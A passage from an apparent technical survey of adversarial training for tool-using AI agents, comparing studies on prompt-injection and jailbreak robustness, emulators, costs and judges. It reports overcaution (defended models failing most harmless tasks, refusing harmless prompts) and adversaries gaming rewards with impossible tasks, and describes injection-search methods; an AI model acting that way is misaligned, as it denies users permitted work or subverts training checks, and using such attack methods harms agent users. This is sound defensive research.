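That version differs from the GRPO one in two other ways. Its judge compares two responses instead of scoring each separately. It also generates training samples from a moving average of each model's recent weights, not the latest weights. Paulus and colleagues removed each of these features from the DPO version in turn. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter chat model.

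| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO with separate scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO without the moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Without either feature, DPO did roughly as badly as GRPO, and on WildJailbreak it did worse, so the algorithm may not have been the main problem. Paulus and colleagues suggest that better settings and rewards might improve the GRPO version.

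With separate scores, both models' rewards looked better during training than with side-by-side comparisons, but the finished model was less safe. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier to exploit.

The calendar example makes it fairly clear why the moving average helps. Averaged weights change more slowly than the latest ones, so each side trains against something like a blend of its opponent's recent versions. This resembles fictitious play with a very short memory, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging behaviour.

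Bullwinkel and colleagues reply that GRPO can be stable. In all twelve runs of their ablation, the defending model stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout. That rules out a complete breakdown, but helpfulness doesn't measure safety, and the WildJailbreak scores of two of their four versions varied by about 15 points or more between runs. GRPO seems workable for co-training if the developer carefully chooses the rewards and the adversary's starting point.

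### Keeping old opponents

Saving old opponents' attacks is the least resource-intensive way to keep training against them. AdvSim2Real, the system of Hashmi and colleagues, trains the agent on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and ordinary tasks. It stores only the attacks, not the agent's responses, so in each round the current agent faces them again and the judge scores its new responses. An old attack that the agent now always resists has no effect on the update, but it affects the update again if the agent later fails to resist it. Replaying old attacks seems sensible, although Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the system without it.

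A saved attack can't respond to what the agent does, so other systems save the adversary itself. Zong and colleagues trace this idea to AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II in a league of opponents. The league included past versions of its players to prevent forgetting and "exploiters" trained to find the main players' weaknesses.

ARLAS trains the agent against saved versions of the adversary, and its code picks one at random, with equal probability, for each episode. The adversary trains only against the latest agent, because otherwise it could earn rewards for attacks that work only on outdated versions.

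This arrangement also makes a narrow adversary less harmful. If the adversary relies on one trick at a time but keeps moving on to new ones, the saved versions together still give the agent varied attacks. In ARLAS, the average embedding distance between all the attacks collected so far rose during training, but this is only weak evidence of how varied any single version's attacks were.

ARLAS also tests an agent trained without the saved adversaries. Against four adversaries, the final agent trained with them leaked data in 12% of episodes on average, and the one trained without them did so in 15%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in different tasks, the rates were 5.4% and 6.6%, compared with 6.3% for the untrained model. SPAG, an older method that pairs only the latest versions of the agent and adversary, also reached 5.4%, so the benchmark gives little evidence that training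 against saved adversaries helps.

The adversaries differed much more than the agents did. Against the untrained agent, the full system's adversary succeeded 55% of the time, while the adversary from the version without a population succeeded only 11% of the time. The full system's agent may therefore have ended up safer because it faced a stronger adversary, rather than because it retained what it learned against earlier ones.

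Zhang and colleagues separated the adversary's history from the agent's. They trained four versions of a 9-billion-parameter tool-using agent, each in a single run, and counted how often each version finished its task without falling for an adaptive attack.

| Past opponents in training | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| The agent meets past adversaries | 52.2% |
| The adversary meets past agents | 52.7% |
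| Both | 54.1% |

The gains are small, and without repeated training runs it is hard to know how much of them is due to chance. Training against past agents did seem to help the adversary. Its success rate against the untrained agent was 58.2% when only the agent trained against past opponents, 63.1% when only the adversary did, and 65.7% when both did. This result goes against ARLAS's choice to train the adversary only against the latest agent. Past agents may help because they react to attacks in different ways.

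Choosing past opponents with equal probability also means that much of the training is against weak ones. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) calculate the probabilities instead. Their adversary designs whole environments, so it is closer to a full emulator than an adversary that plants single injections is. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the agents' policies as Python programs, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving, so no neural networks are trained.

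In each round, GPT-5.2 writes several policies for the newest environment, and the code keeps the best one. It then runs every saved policy in every saved environment and records the success rates $m_{ij}$ of policy $i$ in environment $j$. From this table, it calculates the mix of policies with the best worst case:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}.$$

Finally, GPT-5.2 writes several harder environments, and the code keeps the one in which this mix does worst. GPT-5.2 must build the environments from ready-made functions that guarantee a solution, because otherwise the hardest one would usually be impossible.

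In the calendar example, one policy always rechecks and the other always retries, and the formula gives each a probability of one half. If we added a third policy that rechecks answers and retries after errors, the formula would give it a probability of one.

Sygkounas and colleagues found that the latest policy did worse on earlier environments as training went on, while the calculated mix kept its performance across the whole set. The main results come from one run, and an appendix reports a second. On a driving map that neither run had used, the calculated mix succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy 62% and an equal mix of all saved policies 13%. On three new mazes, the calculated mix and the latest policy succeeded every time, and the equal mix succeeded between 62% and 86% of the time.

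The poor result for COvolve's equal mix isn't evidence against ARLAS, because COvolve mixes old agents, including bad ones, while ARLAS trains one agent against an equal mix of old adversaries. A developer of a tool-using agent would probably also want to train a single agent against a mix of saved emulators, but with calculated weights that favor the emulators that still cause failures. Saved emulators can only preserve traps that training once found, however. If the emulator learned to return stale data in the first round and learned no other traps after that, training against its saved copies would teach the agent nothing about timeouts.

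## Does an agent become more robust against an adversary that adapts?

Agents usually become more robust when the adversary adapts to them during training. The advantage over training against a frozen adversary or a fixed set of attacks ranges from barely measurable to large, and agents trained this way can still be vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

### A frozen adversary and a learning one

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison using AgentSafeEvo, in which an adversary composes whole tasks, including the tools and their replies. They trained the same agent once against an adversary that kept learning and once against a frozen one. The adversary and the agent both started as Qwen3-8B.

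For each scenario, the adversary writes five tasks and the agent attempts each one eight times. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges every attempt on safety and on whether the agent did the legitimate part of the task. Each verdict is worth 1 or −1:

$$R_D = R_{\text{safety}} + R_{\text{utility}}, \qquad R_A = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_{D,j}.$$

The agent's reward $R_D$ is 2 if it safely finishes the legitimate work, 0 if it refuses everything, and −2 if it does harm and leaves the work undone. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns 2. The adversary's reward $R_A$ is the negative of the agent's average reward.

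Because these rewards are zero-sum, the adversary also gains from writing impossible tasks. It is instructed to write tasks that contain enough information to finish, but nothing in the reward enforces this. Wang and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero for the 120 training steps.

The frozen adversary had gone through the same imitation stage as the learning one. It still wrote new tasks throughout the run, but its weights no longer changed. The table compares the resulting agents. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher in the last three.

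| Test | Untrained agent | Frozen adversary | Learning adversary, no task weighting | Full AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 22.91% | 17.84% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 32.89% | 31.25% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.20% | 6.71% | – | 6.18% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.37 | 30.00 | – | 6.53 |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 30.28% | 30.89% | 36.70% | 43.72% |
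| ToolHop, accuracy | 21.84% | 39.43% | 40.07% | 48.04% |
| BFCL-V3, accuracy | 66.13% | 66.73% | – | 65.98% |

Wang and colleagues didn't report results for the version without task weighting on AgentDojo, AgentHarm or BFCL-V3.

The main result is that attack success on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 cases in which an agent's answers or actions could do harm, falls from 31.01% with a frozen adversary to 17.84% with the full system. The full system both lets the adversary learn and gives some tasks more weight than others. Without the weighting, attack success falls to 22.91%, so letting the adversary learn accounts for about 8 of the 13 percentage points.

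The gain from an adapting adversary may be smaller for an emulator that writes only tool outputs. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are instructions hidden in tool outputs, an agent trained against the frozen adversary was almost as resistant as one trained with the full system. The difference was largest on AgentHarm, where the user openly asks for something harmful, and intermediate on MCP Security Bench, which attacks agents through tool descriptions, parameters and responses.

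### Weighting tasks by how much the results vary

Wang and colleagues use the task weights to partly undo GRPO's tendency to count small differences in reward as much as large ones. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on task $i$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average over the tasks written for the same scenario, the task's weight is

$$w_i = 1 + 0.5\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar\sigma}{\max_k |\sigma_k - \bar\sigma|}.$$

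The weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the training code multiplies both models' advantages by them.

Suppose the adversary writes three calendar tasks. The agent earns −2 on every attempt at one, 2 on every attempt at another, and an even mix of 2 and −2 on the third. The mixed task gets a weight of 1.5, the other two get 0.75 each, and the agent learns only from the mixed task.

The adversary's advantage for the task that always defeats the agent drops from 1.22 to 0.92, while its advantage for the mixed task stays at 0. The adversary therefore still learns to prefer the task that always defeats the agent, but more slowly. This weighting likewise slows the adversary's drift towards impossible tasks but doesn't stop it. A reward for a success rate near one half would have favoured the mixed task.

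### Adapting or just stronger?

Wang and colleagues also had adversaries from different stages of training write tasks for 100 new scenarios, and ran agents from different stages on all of them. Against the untrained agent, the adversary's success rate rose from 55.81% after imitation to 92.59% at the end of training. Against the final agent, the final adversary still succeeded 49.82% of the time. Both the adversary and the agent improved with training against opponents from every stage, so neither was just adapting to the other's latest version.

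The frozen adversary was therefore both weaker and unable to adapt. Separating the two effects would require training a new agent against a frozen copy of the finished adversary, which Wang and colleagues didn't do. The finished adversary had clearly learned something general, since its success rate rose from 43.7% after imitation to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

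The frozen adversary was also an 8B model fine-tuned to imitate another model's tasks. The experiment compares a fixed small adversary with a learning one, but doesn't show whether training against a learning 8B adversary works better than training against a prompted frontier model. GPT-Red's comparison with frozen prompted models comes closer to answering that question, but it tested the agents only on chat messages.

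A prompted adversary can adapt too, if a search procedure decides what it tries next. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GLM-5.2 to write prompt injections without changing its weights. For each task, the search keeps a tree whose levels are the step at which to inject, the method of attack and the exact text. It favours branches that have often succeeded, especially where the agent took several steps to go wrong, and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. The search keeps its results from round to round, so branches that the agent has learned to resist lose priority.

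Against an agent that didn't learn, the search's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. When Yang and colleagues instead trained an agent on a fixed set of attacks, attack success fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, leaving the agent little to learn in the remaining rounds. In the final test on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on the fixed set and 4.2% against the one trained with the search. Evidently, an adversary can provide better training than a fixed set of attacks without updating its weights.

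### How large is the advantage elsewhere?

Paulus and colleagues tested a fixed adversary in AdvGame, their system for chat models. This adversary learned to write in the right format but got no reward for attacking better. Zhang and colleagues trained one tool-using agent on fixed injection templates and another against an adversary that learned alongside it, with past opponents mixed in. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the models after training.

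| Study | Test | Fixed attacks or adversary | Learning adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | HarmBench | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Paulus and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Paulus and colleagues | DAN | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed injections | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adaptive injections | 31.0% | 25.8% |

Training against the learning adversary gives better results in every row, but the difference is tiny on HarmBench and the fixed injections, where both methods already stopped most attacks.

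Other choices can matter more than whether the adversary learns. The fixed-template agent in the table trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards. When Zhang and colleagues used GRPO on the same templates, adaptive injections succeeded 39.8% of the time, hardly better than the untrained agent's 41.3%. (They took that agent from step 50, where its training reward peaked, and the co-trained one from step 430, so the algorithm may not deserve all the blame.)

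Good examples made the biggest difference of all. After co-training, Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, work on tasks while the saved adversaries attacked them. They kept 5,760 runs in which the task was finished safely, and trained the agent to imitate them. Adaptive injections then succeeded only 0.2% of the time. A separate experiment varied the agent's starting point and the attacks that the teachers faced:

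| Starting agent | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitating the teachers' responses to fixed attacks, without reinforcement learning, reduced attack success to 15.0%, compared with 25.8% for co-training without teachers. The trained adversaries still helped by preparing the agent and by getting more useful examples from the teachers. But this approach needs a teacher that already resists the attacks, and a developer training the strongest available model may not have one.

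### Attacks unlike those in training

Mou and colleagues trained agents on predefined attacks in ToolHazard, their collection of programmed environments. Each agent first imitated successful attack-free runs, then trained with GRPO in environments that contained injections. Its reward was its score on the user's task minus its score on the injected task. To test transfer, they trained an 8B agent on three styles of injection and tested it on three others.

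| Training | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.19% | 65.57% |
| Practice without attacks | 28.75% | 71.98% |
| The three other styles | 26.92% | 73.31% |
| All six styles | 25.45% | 74.59% |

Robustness does carry over to unseen styles, as Mou and colleagues conclude from this, but ordinary practice accounts for 8.4 of the 10.3 points. Much of the progress of Hashmi and colleagues' web agent also came from ordinary practice. Training on the attacks mattered more on AgentDojo, where practice alone lowered attack success only from 29.16% to 27.08%, while training on all six styles lowered it to 18.34%.

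Agents trained against learning adversaries also have trouble with unfamiliar attacks. When Zhang and colleagues froze their finished agent and trained new adversaries against it, starting from an earlier adversary, the attack success rate never rose above 0.6%. But on AgentLAB, a benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, 14.1% succeeded, compared with 37.4% against the untrained agent and 15.8% against the co-trained agent. The examples that had nearly eliminated the familiar attacks therefore made little difference on AgentLAB. A developer who tested only with adversaries from the same family would have greatly overestimated the agent's robustness.

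AdvGame shows the same weakness in chat. Paulus and colleagues trained on requests from WildJailbreak, and attack success against their Llama model fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on that benchmark, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild. The problem isn't inevitable, since attack success on DAN fell from 36.3% to 10.3% for their Qwen model.

Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results. They tested their agent on two sets of adaptive attacks that it hadn't trained on, AutoDojo and ASPI, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Against the best rival defence, the attacks succeeded 18.9% and 17.5% of the time. But they didn't test their own fixed-set agent on these attacks, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the adaptive search.

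### What does the agent lose?

An agent can avoid every attack by doing nothing, and some defences push models towards inaction. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that models trained to resist attacks failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the models they were based on. These failures came before the models had read any tool output, so suspicious content in it can't have caused them.

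Rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task seems to prevent most of this. When Yang and colleagues removed that part of the reward, the share of tasks their agent completed when not under attack fell from 77.9% to 57.4%, below the untrained model's 63.2%. Attack success also rose, from 4.2% to 11.9%.

The agent in AgentSafeEvo also improved on some capability tests. ALFWorld tests planning in a simulated household, and ToolHop's questions require passing results from one tool to the next. Without task weighting, training against the learning adversary raised the ALFWorld score about 6 points above training against the frozen one, but barely changed the ToolHop score. Accuracy on BFCL-V3, the function-calling test, stayed about the same throughout. The gains may have occurred because half of the training scenarios were harmless, and the adversary earned more reward by making those tasks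 difficult too.

The safest agent was a worse planner than the one trained with the full system, though. When Wang and colleagues applied the task weights only to the adversary, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 14.13%, lower than with the full system. But the agent scored 29.05% on ALFWorld, compared with 43.72% for the full system and 30.28% before any training.

Averages can also hide losses. Without attacks, Zhang and colleagues' final agent completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 77.9% for the untrained agent. But in one test on travel tasks, imitating the teachers lowered safe completion by 15 points while attack success stayed at 2.86%.

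Refusals of harmless prompts are also easy to miss. After AdvGame training, Paulus and colleagues' Llama model complied with 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are built like jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The Qwen model's compliance on WildJailbreak fell less, from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama adversary was too weak to write harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so the defending model got little practice at answering them.

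An agent may also stop asking questions. AgentSafeEvo instructs its agent not to ask the user for confirmation or clarification. This simplifies automated training, but an agent that finds two Jane Smiths on a guest list should ask which one is the dog walker.

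## What does each approach cost?

A prompted emulator costs almost nothing to set up, but the developer pays for every tool output the emulator writes. A trained emulator costs more at the start, but it may be a smaller model that is much cheaper to run. Which is cheaper overall depends mostly on how many episodes (complete agent runs) the developer needs.

### The break-even point

Let $N$ be the number of episodes and $n$ the number of tool calls in each. A call costs $p$ with the prompted emulator and $q$ with the trained one, and training costs $F$. The total costs are

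$$C_{\text{prompted}} = Nnp, \qquad C_{\text{trained}} = F + Nnq,$$

and they are equal when

$$N^* = \frac{F}{n(p-q)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that training costs \$2,000, an episode has 20 tool calls, and a call costs \$0.010 with the prompted emulator and \$0.001 with the trained one. The trained emulator then saves \$0.18 per episode (\$0.02 instead of \$0.20) and recovers its training cost after about 11,100 episodes.

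That is a lot for a test but not for a training run. Hashmi and colleagues needed about 1,200 episodes to test four versions of their agent against the prompted model Kimi-K3, and the saving on those would be only \$216. Tang and colleagues trained their agent for 200 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 25,600 episodes. The saving on those would be about \$4,600.

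Retraining can easily cancel the saving. The table shows how many episodes per agent a developer with five agents must run to break even, at the same illustrative prices.

| Training plan | Total training cost | Break-even episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Train once and reuse the emulator | \$2,000 | 2,200 |
| Train once, then update it for \$500 per new agent | \$4,000 | 4,400 |
| Train from scratch for each agent | \$10,000 | 11,100 |

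A developer who trains a new adversary for each agent and runs 5,000 episodes per agent loses \$1,100 on every agent. Reusing an adversary is plausible for testing, since trained adversaries often work against models they never trained with. It is less attractive for training, because an agent usually learns less from a frozen adversary than from one that keeps learning.

The formula also assumes that the trained emulator is cheaper per call, but any saving comes from its smaller size rather than its training. A developer can also prompt a small model, as Tang and colleagues do with an open 8-billion-parameter model on their own GPUs. If the prompted model is the same size as the trained one, $p$ equals $q$ and there is no break-even point. Spending the \$2,000 is then worthwhile only if the trained emulator produces better traps.

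The price of a call also rises during an episode, because the emulator rereads the whole transcript each time. Suppose its instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each call adds 500. It reads 135,000 tokens over 20 calls and 470,000 over 40, about 3.5 times as many for twice the calls. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but long episodes still cost disproportionately more.

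### The price of a failure

A developer who is testing an agent wants failures, not episodes. Each episode also involves running the agent and judging the result, at a cost of $a$. If the emulator makes the agent fail in a share $s$ of episodes, each failure costs

$$\frac{a + np}{s}$$

with the prompted emulator. The same formula with $q$ in place of $p$ gives the running cost per failure with the trained one.

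If an agent run costs $a = \$0.05$, an episode costs \$0.25 with the prompted emulator and \$0.07 with the trained one. The trained emulator then costs less per agent failure found, as long as it finds failures at more than 28% of the prompted emulator's rate. If an agent run costs $a = \$0.50$, the episodes cost \$0.70 and \$0.52, and the threshold rises to 74%, because an emulator that finds failures less often needs more agent runs to find each one, and those runs are now more expensive.

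Hashmi and colleagues' trained adversaries lowered the untrained agent's completion rate about 52% as much as Kimi-K3 did. At these prices, the trained adversaries would eventually be more cost-effective than Kimi-K3 for the cheap agent, but never for the expensive one.

Repeated failures should count only once, which can change the result completely. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, an adversary trained with ordinary reinforcement learning needed eleven times as many attacks per distinct success as a prompted archive did.

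Finding a failure also takes more attempts as agents improve. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, a model that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That is an average of more than 25 attempts per success, and GPT-Red can test several drafts within each attempt.

### Why agent runs dominate the training cost

A calendar record may be only 50 tokens long, but finding out whether it makes the agent fail can take a dozen further steps by the agent, plus a judge to read the result. Suppose training has $U$ updates, each with $B$ tool calls to answer, and the adversary writes $G$ outputs for each call. If writing an output costs $w$ and the agent continues $r$ times from each one, the training cost is roughly

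$$F \approx U B G\,(w + ra),$$

plus the cost of updating the weights. The product $ra$ is usually much larger than $w$.

In Tava's experiments, the adversary wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before each of 24 updates, or 36,864 attacks per run and 110,592 over three runs. Testing each attack took only one reply from a small chat model and one verdict from a judge.

If each attack had instead needed one agent run at \$0.05, the agent runs would have cost about \$1,840, close to the illustrative \$2,000. At \$0.50 per run, they would have cost about \$18,400, and the break-even point would have risen from 11,100 episodes to about 102,000. Running the agent four times from each output, to estimate the failure rate more reliably, would have quadrupled the cost of the agent runs.

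Many of these runs contribute little or nothing to learning. Tava's code used at most 512 of the 1,536 attacks collected for each update, to keep any single update from changing the adversary too much, so at least two thirds never entered the loss directly. When Hashmi and colleagues first updated their agent, all six attempts had the same outcome in 178 of 300 groups, so those 1,068 runs had no effect on the update.

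A developer can reduce the expense by replaying injections on saved runs, as Hashmi and colleagues do, so that the agent doesn't repeat the steps before the injection. A developer can also check whether an attack is valid before the agent's final run, as Wallace and colleagues do, and may be able to skip that run if the attack is invalid.

### Reported figures

The published figures are hard to compare because the studies trained different things and reported their costs differently. The run counts below are calculated from the stated settings. The figure for Wang and colleagues assumes that their batch size of 64 means 64 scenarios.

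| Work | What learned | Runs in training | Hardware or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmi and colleagues, one round without an adversary | Task-writing model and agent | Up to 3,600 agent runs | Two RTX 6000 Pro GPUs for 20 hours 46 minutes |
| Tang and colleagues | Agent only | 25,600 agent runs | Eight H20 GPUs |
| Tava, one run | Adversary and chat model | 36,864 chat replies | One A100 GPU |
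| Wang and colleagues | Adversary and agent | About 307,200 agent runs | Four GPUs for each model |
| Wallace and colleagues | Adversary and a population of agents | – | About as much as reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT-5 model |

Hashmi and colleagues recorded one round, which used 41.54 GPU-hours, or about 42 GPU-seconds per agent run. At an illustrative \$2 per GPU-hour, the round would cost about \$83. Their full procedure has six rounds, so it might cost around \$500 in GPU time, and probably more because the adversarial rounds replay each injection on several saved runs. They give no price for the whole procedure because they didn't measure its token use or API charges.

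Wang and colleagues ran their agent far more often. At 42 GPU-seconds per run, their 307,200 runs would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because their agent is twice as large and their adversary writes the tool replies in advance, so no simulator has to generate them during the run. Their judge was also more than three times the size of the agent.

GPT-Red costs far more than the other approaches. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety, and few organisations could afford anything similar. But OpenAI can spread the cost, because it has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.2 and also uses GPT-Red to evaluate new models.

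Testing with prompted adversaries can be very cheap. Hashmi and colleagues spent less than \$40 on API calls for Kimi-K3 and the judge, or about 3 cents per episode. Even if a trained adversary cost nothing to run and needed no judge, it would take about 60,000 such episodes to recover \$2,000 in training costs. A full emulator would cost more per episode, because Kimi-K3 only requested injections and a separate 14-billion-parameter model wrote the web pages.

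In agent training, the bill for a prompted emulator grows quickly. Simia, the system from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, calls o4-mini for every response from the environment and once more to judge the outcome. With 16 attempts at a task and up to 40 rounds per attempt, one task can require 656 calls in a single update. Over 64 updates, that makes about 42,000 calls for each task in the batch, or \$420 at one cent per call. With a batch of 16 tasks, the cost would be about \$6,700. (The paper's list of settings gives a limit of 25 rounds, which would lower these figures by more than a third.)

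A local emulator avoids the API charges but takes up hardware. Tang and colleagues used four of their eight GPUs to serve the emulator and the other four to train the agent. They also kept the batch to 16 tasks because a larger one could have overloaded the emulator's server. They still paid about \$30 per evaluation run for GPT-4.1 to play the user in τ²-bench. To save money, they limited the length of those conversations and left τ²-bench out of their follow-up experiments.

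### Judges and validity checks

Both approaches need a judge, but training needs a more reliable one, because nobody can check the verdicts on 300,000 runs by hand.

Writing a good judge takes careful work. Wang and colleagues give theirs a seven-step procedure for deciding whether the agent acted safely, and a separate standard for whether it finished the legitimate part of the task. Hashmi and colleagues found that their judge had accepted two runs in which the agent submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. For another task, it accepted all six attempts even though their totals were wrong. It also rejected some runs in which a limit of 1,500 characters per page had hidden completed form fields from it.

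A program that checks the final result is more reliable, but someone has to write it. For each of their 150 test tasks, Hashmi and colleagues specified the correct field values, the fields the agent must not change, and the buttons it must not press. A program that applied these rules to runs in a real browser showed that the judge had accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the failed runs. A developer who wants an emulator to invent new tasks can't write such rules in advance.

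### Failed runs and tuning

The price of one training run also excludes failed runs. If a developer has to train an emulator five times to get one good version, the training cost rises from \$2,000 to \$10,000, and the break-even point rises from 11,100 episodes to about 55,600.

Tava took several precautions against this. His code raised the learning rate gradually at the start of each update, limited how far an update could move the adversary, and skipped updates with too few useful attacks. It would also have stopped a run if more than 20% of attacks were invalid three times in a row, if the success rate collapsed after an earlier peak, or if the code skipped six consecutive updates. None of these conditions occurred, but such rules limit how much a developer can lose on a bad run. Tava still stopped after twelve rounds, partly for budget reasons, and did not run the planned tests on unseen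 requests.

Prompted emulators need tuning too. Besides their main experiment with the 8B agent, Tang and colleagues report results for 16 variants that change the difficulty settings or the information the emulator receives. If each variant took a full training run, the variants added about 400,000 episodes. Someone who reuses their settings can skip most of this work, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that having so many settings makes the best combination hard to find.

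Hashmi and colleagues had to abandon a third set of runs with Kimi-K3, a hosted model, because of rate limits. They also warn that the provider may change the model, which may make the test impossible to repeat exactly. Using a hosted model also means sending the agent's transcripts to another company, which requires safeguards if they contain private data.

### Securing the adversary

A model trained to make agents fail could also help someone attack them, so the developer has to protect its weights and the attacks it writes. A prompted emulator needs less protection, because its instructions are fairly easy to write and its abilities come from a model that other people can already use.

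Tava kept the trained adversaries and the text of their attacks private. He limited the training jobs' outgoing network connections to approved addresses, included a switch to stop the scripts, and used no production systems or outside APIs. Avoiding outside APIs would prevent a developer whose agent runs on a commercial model from training the adversary against that model.

Researchers disagree about how much to publish. Wang and colleagues withhold the procedure that generated their adversary's training examples because others could misuse it. Hashmi and colleagues release their trained adversaries, arguing that developers should test defences against adversaries that adapt. Releasing a 4-billion-parameter adversary that has only attacked simulated web pages seems much easier to justify than releasing one like GPT-Red, which has manipulated the prices and orders of a working vending machine.

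## Do the findings hold for ordinary tool faults?

Most of the trained adversaries described so far plant hostile instructions. Only some of the lessons from red-teaming seem to apply to emulators that instead produce timeouts, stale records and malformed results.

Agents have room to improve at handling tool faults. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) injected tool failures into customer-service and function-calling benchmarks and tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 model and task-set combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was deliberately harsh. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five random faults per episode.

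### A fault has no goal

An attacker who plants an instruction wants the agent to do something specific. *PIPETTE* (2026), which covers training against prompt injections, pairs each user task with an injected task, so a developer can check whether the agent carried out the injected one. The right response is nearly always to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task.

With an ordinary fault, the only sign is that the user's task went wrong, which also happens when the tools work. The right response depends on what broke. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what each training episode requires. In some episodes the original tool still works, so the agent should retry it. In others, the code blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent has to find another that gives the same information. In the rest, the code blocks every tool that could provide it,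 and the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

They do this because purely random faults make an agent's choices hard to judge. If a timeout happens to clear on the next call, an agent that blindly retries everything looks robust. If the timeout persists, a sensible attempt to recover may earn nothing. An emulator rewarded when the agent fails would face the same noise, and could earn credit for a timeout just because it lasted longer than the others.

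Faults also make tasks impossible more easily than injections do, because an injection usually leaves the correct information in place, while a fault often removes or replaces it. If the calendar times out on every call and no email mentions the budget meeting, no agent can order the right taxi, and the best it can do is tell the user. Benchmark checkers often don't reward an agent for correctly stopping. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained on episodes with every route blocked but, for this reason, left them out of the test scores. They also chose not to add a reward for stopping, since an agent might learn to give up too early.

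### How often do real tools fail?

An attacker can choose the most damaging moment and wording, but server outages happen regardless of what the agent is doing. Frequency therefore matters more for faults than for attacks. *Agent-Reflex* provides some of the best data on fault frequency, sorting the 24,510 errors in its log into eight families.

| Kind of error | Share of logged errors | Suitable response |
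|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Renew the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action went through, then retry |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the item |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Read the message before choosing |
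| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait or combine requests |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Retry |

These shares are only a rough guide to real services, because the log comes from agents working through benchmarks. Missing resources and invalid arguments make up about a fifth of the errors, and many of those could be the agent's own mistakes, so another agent would produce a different mix. The log also counts only visible errors. A calendar that returned 10:00 for a meeting at 14:00 would count as a success, so the log can't show how often real tools return stale data.

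*Agent-Reflex* builds its practice environments by replacing about 20% of tool returns with errors, drawn evenly from the eight families rather than at the logged rates. Network failures therefore make up 12.5% of the injected faults, about forty times their share of the log. This gives the agent enough practice with rare faults, but the same mix would be misleading in a test. Suppose an agent fails after 10% of server errors and 60% of network errors. An even mix of the two gives a failure rate of 35%, while the logged proportions give about 10%. A developer can still test both kinds equally often if the final average weights each by its logged frequency.

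### The missing comparison

Searches of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that trains an emulator by reinforcement learning to write ordinary tool faults and compares it with a prompted one. A wider search might find one. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Fission-GRPO, a method that uses a learned error simulator to turn an agent's failures into corrective exercises. This sounds close, but the short description in *SEAL* mentions neither a reward for making the agent fail nor a comparison with a prompted simulator.

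The nearest evidence comes from *GenEnv*, which compares a trained simulator with an untrained one. The simulator writes whole tasks instead of tool faults, and its reward is highest when the agent succeeds half of the time. The simulator and the agent both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each epoch, the simulator writes a batch of variations on a task and the agent attempts them. The code discards batches with success rates below 40% or above 60%, then trains the simulator to imitate the tasks that remain, with more weight on those closest to 50%.

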